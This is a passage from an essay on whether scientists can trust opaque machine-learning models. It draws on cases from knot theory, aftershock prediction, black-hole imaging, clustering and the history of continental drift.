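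His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as the volume of the space around it, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know exactly how. A team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there probably was a connection. The team then measured how strongly the network's error responded to each input. Three inputs stood out, namely the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and a number λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. For example, if λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, the ratio is 4 − 4i and the slope is 4.

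Their first conjecture about the slope failed on knots that they constructed to break it. They revised it and proved that, for a large class of knots,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol × inj⁻³

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes, and c is a constant. A knot with a slope of 4 should thus have a signature somewhere near 2, with more leeway if the volume is large or the space is narrow. The proof doesn't mention the network. If the network had been badly trained, or had reached its 78% by some accident, the theorem would still be true.

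Duede argues that the team didn't have to look inside the network even to pick out the three inputs. The inputs already had names, so the mathematicians could have tried combinations of them one after another. This works for a short list of knot quantities, but 2,000 genes form about 1.3 billion sets of three, so a biologist would depend much more on an attribution method to know where to look. The method still wouldn't have to be right, provided that the biologist then tested the genes in another way, though it would waste a lot of time if it often picked out the wrong ones.

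Duede's second case is less convincing. Geologists predict poorly where the aftershocks of an earthquake will occur. A measure called the AUC gives the probability that a method ranks a place with an aftershock above a place without one. Existing theory scored 0.583, hardly better than a coin toss, and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, all describing stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede considers this a large improvement in the theory of earthquakes. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in *Nature* that a simple formula with two fitted parameters predicted the aftershocks as well as the network, which had thousands. The network's success was a real hint that the old theory could be improved, but researchers didn't need an opaque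 model to find that out, which is roughly what Rudin would have predicted. The case supports Kapoor and colleagues' request that researchers justify the baselines against which they compare a model.

Duede defends only some uses of opaque models. He thinks opacity is an obstacle when the output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure. A good score on held-out data gives the finding some support, but in his view usually less than most disciplines require before they call a claim justified.

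### Trust based on a record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek disagree with him on that last point. In 2018 they defended computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher may believe a program's output if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. Scientists have treated other instruments this way. Biologists learned to trust microscopes largely by using them on things they could check, though few could have derived the optics.

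A model's good record may not hold for data from a different source. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10% on some 2,000 simulated universes, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. A network trained on the second program failed on the first in the same way. Each network had been accurate only on universes made by one program, so nobody could tell from the scores which of them, if either, would work on the real universe. The COVID-19 classifier of Kauffmann and colleagues had the same weakness. Its overall score was good, but it gave many false alarms on scans from one source.

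Emily Sullivan offers a better account of what was missing in such cases. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon, prevents scientists from understanding the phenomenon through the model, and that complexity and opacity don't in themselves prevent this. The adrenal cancer classifier fits her account. Critics worked out a rule that it could have used, down to nine decimal places, but learned nothing about tumours from it, because the numbers had no connection with any virus. Link uncertainty is lower for an opaque network that finds skin cancer in photographs if dermatologists already know that cancers look different from harmless spots.

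Sullivan's distinction is harder to maintain without such background knowledge. Scientists need some idea of what a model responds to before they can look for evidence that connects it with the world. Eye doctors can't check whether a model detects a person's sex from a real difference between retinas until someone proposes a difference to measure. Finding out how the model works is then the first step towards the evidence Sullivan asks for, even if it can't replace that evidence.

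### Checks from outside the black box

Doboszewski and Elder try to say when a record is good enough. They start with an easy case. Volunteers had marked 1,488 asteroid trails in photographs from the Hubble telescope, and a network trained on these searched the whole archive and proposed 2,487 more. Astronomers looked at them and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. The network was far from perfect and nobody knew how it worked, but that hardly mattered, because a person can look at a photograph and see whether there is a trail.

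Black holes are harder, because nobody can look at one by other means. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes across the world, and their measurements are so sparse that many different images would fit them. Programs fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is smooth. The astronomers have also fallen behind with their data. They published the first image, from observations made in 2017, after two years, but the image from the 2018 observations took until 2024. A fast neural network would help, if they could trust it. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions:

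1. The training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers first test the method where they already know the answer from other work.
4. Where they don't, the results agree with those of independent methods.

They consider the first two always necessary. The third applies to routine work, such as watching a known black hole for changes, and the fourth applies to exploratory work. If a method meets the relevant conditions, they see little need to make it explainable. If it doesn't, they would not accept a discovery that rests mainly on machine learning.

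The telescope team already works in the fourth way with ordinary programs. It made many images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using several methods, and sorted them by shape into four clusters. Three of the four showed a ring. The ring appeared with every method, so the team believes it is real. The bright spots on the ring moved when the method or the settings changed, so the team treats them as products of the processing.

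The same black hole also gives an example of opacity that does matter. The team compared its simulations of hot gas around the black hole with 11 facts from observation, and no simulation reproduced all of them. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer. The physics might be incomplete, one of the 11 measurements might be wrong, or the calculations might be too coarse, and the simulations are so complicated that nobody can tell which. Doboszewski and Elder think scientists do need to open this black box. Their two examples suggest that people can leave a method unexplained as long as it passes its checks, but will want an explanation once it fails, because they need one to fix it.

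Methods that people understand can also produce results that scientists can't confirm. PRIMO, a program that isn't a neural network and isn't especially hard to understand, used existing measurements of another black hole to make an image twice as sharp as the original. It had learned from 30,720 simulated pictures how fine details usually go together with coarse ones. Its makers tested it on several kinds of simulated black holes, with good results. But the details in the real image are finer than the telescope can resolve, so no other image from the telescope can confirm them. Critics of PRIMO only need to ask whether real black holes resemble the simulated ones, not how the program works.

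Ratti analyses this in terms of epistemic control, which has two parts. Scientists can *track* a method if they can establish that it meets the standards of their field, and they can *trace* it if they can tell how it arrived at its result. Both come in degrees. His main claim is that how much control scientists lose depends on what they want. Cancer researchers who want to explain how a tumour grows need to know which molecules act on which others, and they can't learn this from a model with thousands of interacting features. Adding features typically improves the model's predictions but makes it a worse explanation. If the researchers only want to sort tumours into classes, they can check the classes against clinical and laboratory measurements, and how the model works matters much less.

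He adds that people still make many decisions even when the network is opaque. They choose the data and decide what counts as representative. They also decide whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, and so what the training should reward. Colleagues can criticise all of these choices.

Ratti's last argument is a warning about whole fields, while the others here concern single results. Because the tools are good at predicting and sorting, they push a field towards questions about prediction and sorting. Even if every paper were sound, biologists might end up with thousands of classes of tumour and fewer explanations of cancer than they would otherwise have had. Refusing individual papers would be a clumsy response. Funding bodies could do more by paying for the slow work of following up a class once someone has found it.

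### Groups without an answer key

Most of these arguments assume that someone can eventually find out whether the output was right. For example, the photograph either shows an asteroid or it doesn't. Clustering often has no such right answer, and statisticians dispute whether true clusters exist at all. The checklists are also hard to apply to clustering. Kapoor and colleagues' checklist covers methods that work without labels, but several of its items concern the outcome a model predicts, and a clustering doesn't predict an outcome.

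Under these conditions, it is hard to establish how reliable a method is. Researchers can measure how often it recovers groups planted in artificial data, but its reliability in a field also depends on how many of the field's tables contain groups. Suppose that a method, combined with a statistical test, finds the right groups in 95% of the tables that have them and reports false groups in only 5% of the tables that don't. If half of the tables in a field contain groups, 95% of the reported groupings will be real. If one table in ten does, the figure is 68%, and if one in a hundred does, it is 16%. The share of tables with groups is probably high for blood cells, since immunologists had found many kinds of cell before anyone clustered them, but nobody knows what it is for psychiatric patients. A method that does well on artificial data could therefore be trustworthy in one field and mostly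 wrong in another.

Even a transparent model can divide patients into groups that don't exist. A decision tree might split them by whether their score is above 20, a rule every doctor could read. But if the scores vary smoothly from 0 to 40, there are not two kinds of patient. Following Rudin's advice would make it obvious what the groups are, which helps critics, but it can't show that the groups are real. Creel's three kinds of transparency would likewise let a colleague repeat the analysis exactly, but the result would be the same unreal groups.

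Ratti's comparison with clinical and laboratory measurements has a problem when the classes are supposed to be new. Classes that agree perfectly with measurements doctors already use add nothing. If they disagree, either the classes are wrong or the old measurements missed something, and the comparison can't show which. Partial agreement is more informative, especially with a measurement that wasn't used to form the groups. The best example is that two of the groups of stars formed from chemical data matched star clusters astronomers already knew from their positions. Such a match also satisfies Doboszewski and Elder's fourth condition much better than running several clustering programs on one table would, because any errors in the table's measurements would affect all the programs.

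Duede's position needs the least adjustment. It treats a cluster as only a hypothesis, so it doesn't matter how anyone arrived at it. Zheng and colleagues could test whether crowded droplets explained their odd group of blood cells without knowing why k-means had put those cells together. But if scientists can't test a group with an experiment or independent measurement, then on Duede's account it remains a hypothesis, and calling it a discovery would be a mistake, no matter how stable it is or how well someone can explain the clustering.

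### The continents that nobody could move

People who say science should not refuse unexplained results often cite continental drift. They present it as a true result that scientists rejected because nobody could explain it. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together and to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades.

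The historian Naomi Oreskes disputes that version in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999). By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below the crust could carry the continents. His proposal was fairly close to the modern explanation, but it changed few minds. Oreskes finds that American geologists objected at least as much to Wegener's way of arguing. They thought a scientist should collect observations first and weigh several hypotheses against them, and Wegener seemed to them to have started with his conclusion. Drift also conflicted with how they had learned to do geology and with their account of what holds mountains up.

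They accepted continental drift in the 1960s for a different reason. Surveys of the ocean floor found stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions, with matching patterns on both sides of the underwater ridges. This is what one would expect if new rock forms at a ridge, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time, and then moves away on either side. Henry Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy* (2012) also treats this kind of evidence as decisive. Geophysicists kept arguing about what drives the plates after nearly all of them had accepted that the plates move.

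The episode supports the views of Sullivan and of Doboszewski and Elder more than either extreme. An explanation was available for 30 years without persuading people, but a new, independent kind of evidence persuaded them within a few years, before there was agreement on the cause. A single case is limited evidence, particularly one that became famous because the sceptics turned out to be wrong. Unexplained claims that scientists rejected and never had to revisit get much less attention.

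The comparison also has a more basic flaw. Geologists didn't know what moved the continents, but they knew how Wegener had arrived at his claim, and anyone could look at the fossils. With an opaque model, scientists don't know how the model got from the data to the claim. That gap is more serious because an error in the process could make the claim false, leaving nothing to explain. So the history gives scientists much more reason to tolerate a fact without a known cause than a method that nobody can check.

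### Publishing, believing and acting

A rule against publishing unexplained results would have delayed the fingerprint paper, perhaps for years. It would have done little to stop the cancer microbiome paper, which included importance scores for every classifier and so offered explanations of a sort. Publishing that paper with its data allowed others to find its errors, but by then more than a dozen other studies had used those data. Refusing papers whose data and code nobody can inspect would be a better rule than refusing those whose models nobody can explain. Journals could start by enforcing it, since researchers often break their promises to share. When patients' privacy rules out releasing the data, Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing synthetic data, which at least lets others run the code.

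Whether scientists should believe a result depends most on how much independent evidence supports it. An explanation can add to that evidence, mainly by suggesting what to measure next, and it is most useful where there are few other ways to check the result. Clustering is one such area, so scientists have especially good reason to want explanations there, even though an explanation can't settle whether a group exists.

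Whether to act on a result depends on more than the evidence that it is correct. Doboszewski and Elder observe that a biased picture of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a sentence, and in particular to be sure that race was not among them. Two programs, only one of which used race, could predict reoffending equally well, and their accuracy would not show which one it was. A court therefore has good reason to refuse a prediction that nobody can explain, even if it is probably correct.

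Medicine is usually different, because patients care more about getting better than about the reasoning behind a prescription. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. A hospital could test an unexplained grouping of patients by using it to choose treatments for a randomly selected half of them and treating the other half as usual. If the first half did clearly better, doctors would have a good reason to use the groups, even if they only divided a continuum.

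They would have to be careful about how long they relied on that trial. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, but a hospital replaces its scanners, updates its software and begins to see different patients. If nobody knows what the grouping depends on, the hospital can't tell which of these changes could make it unreliable, so it has to check again after each one.
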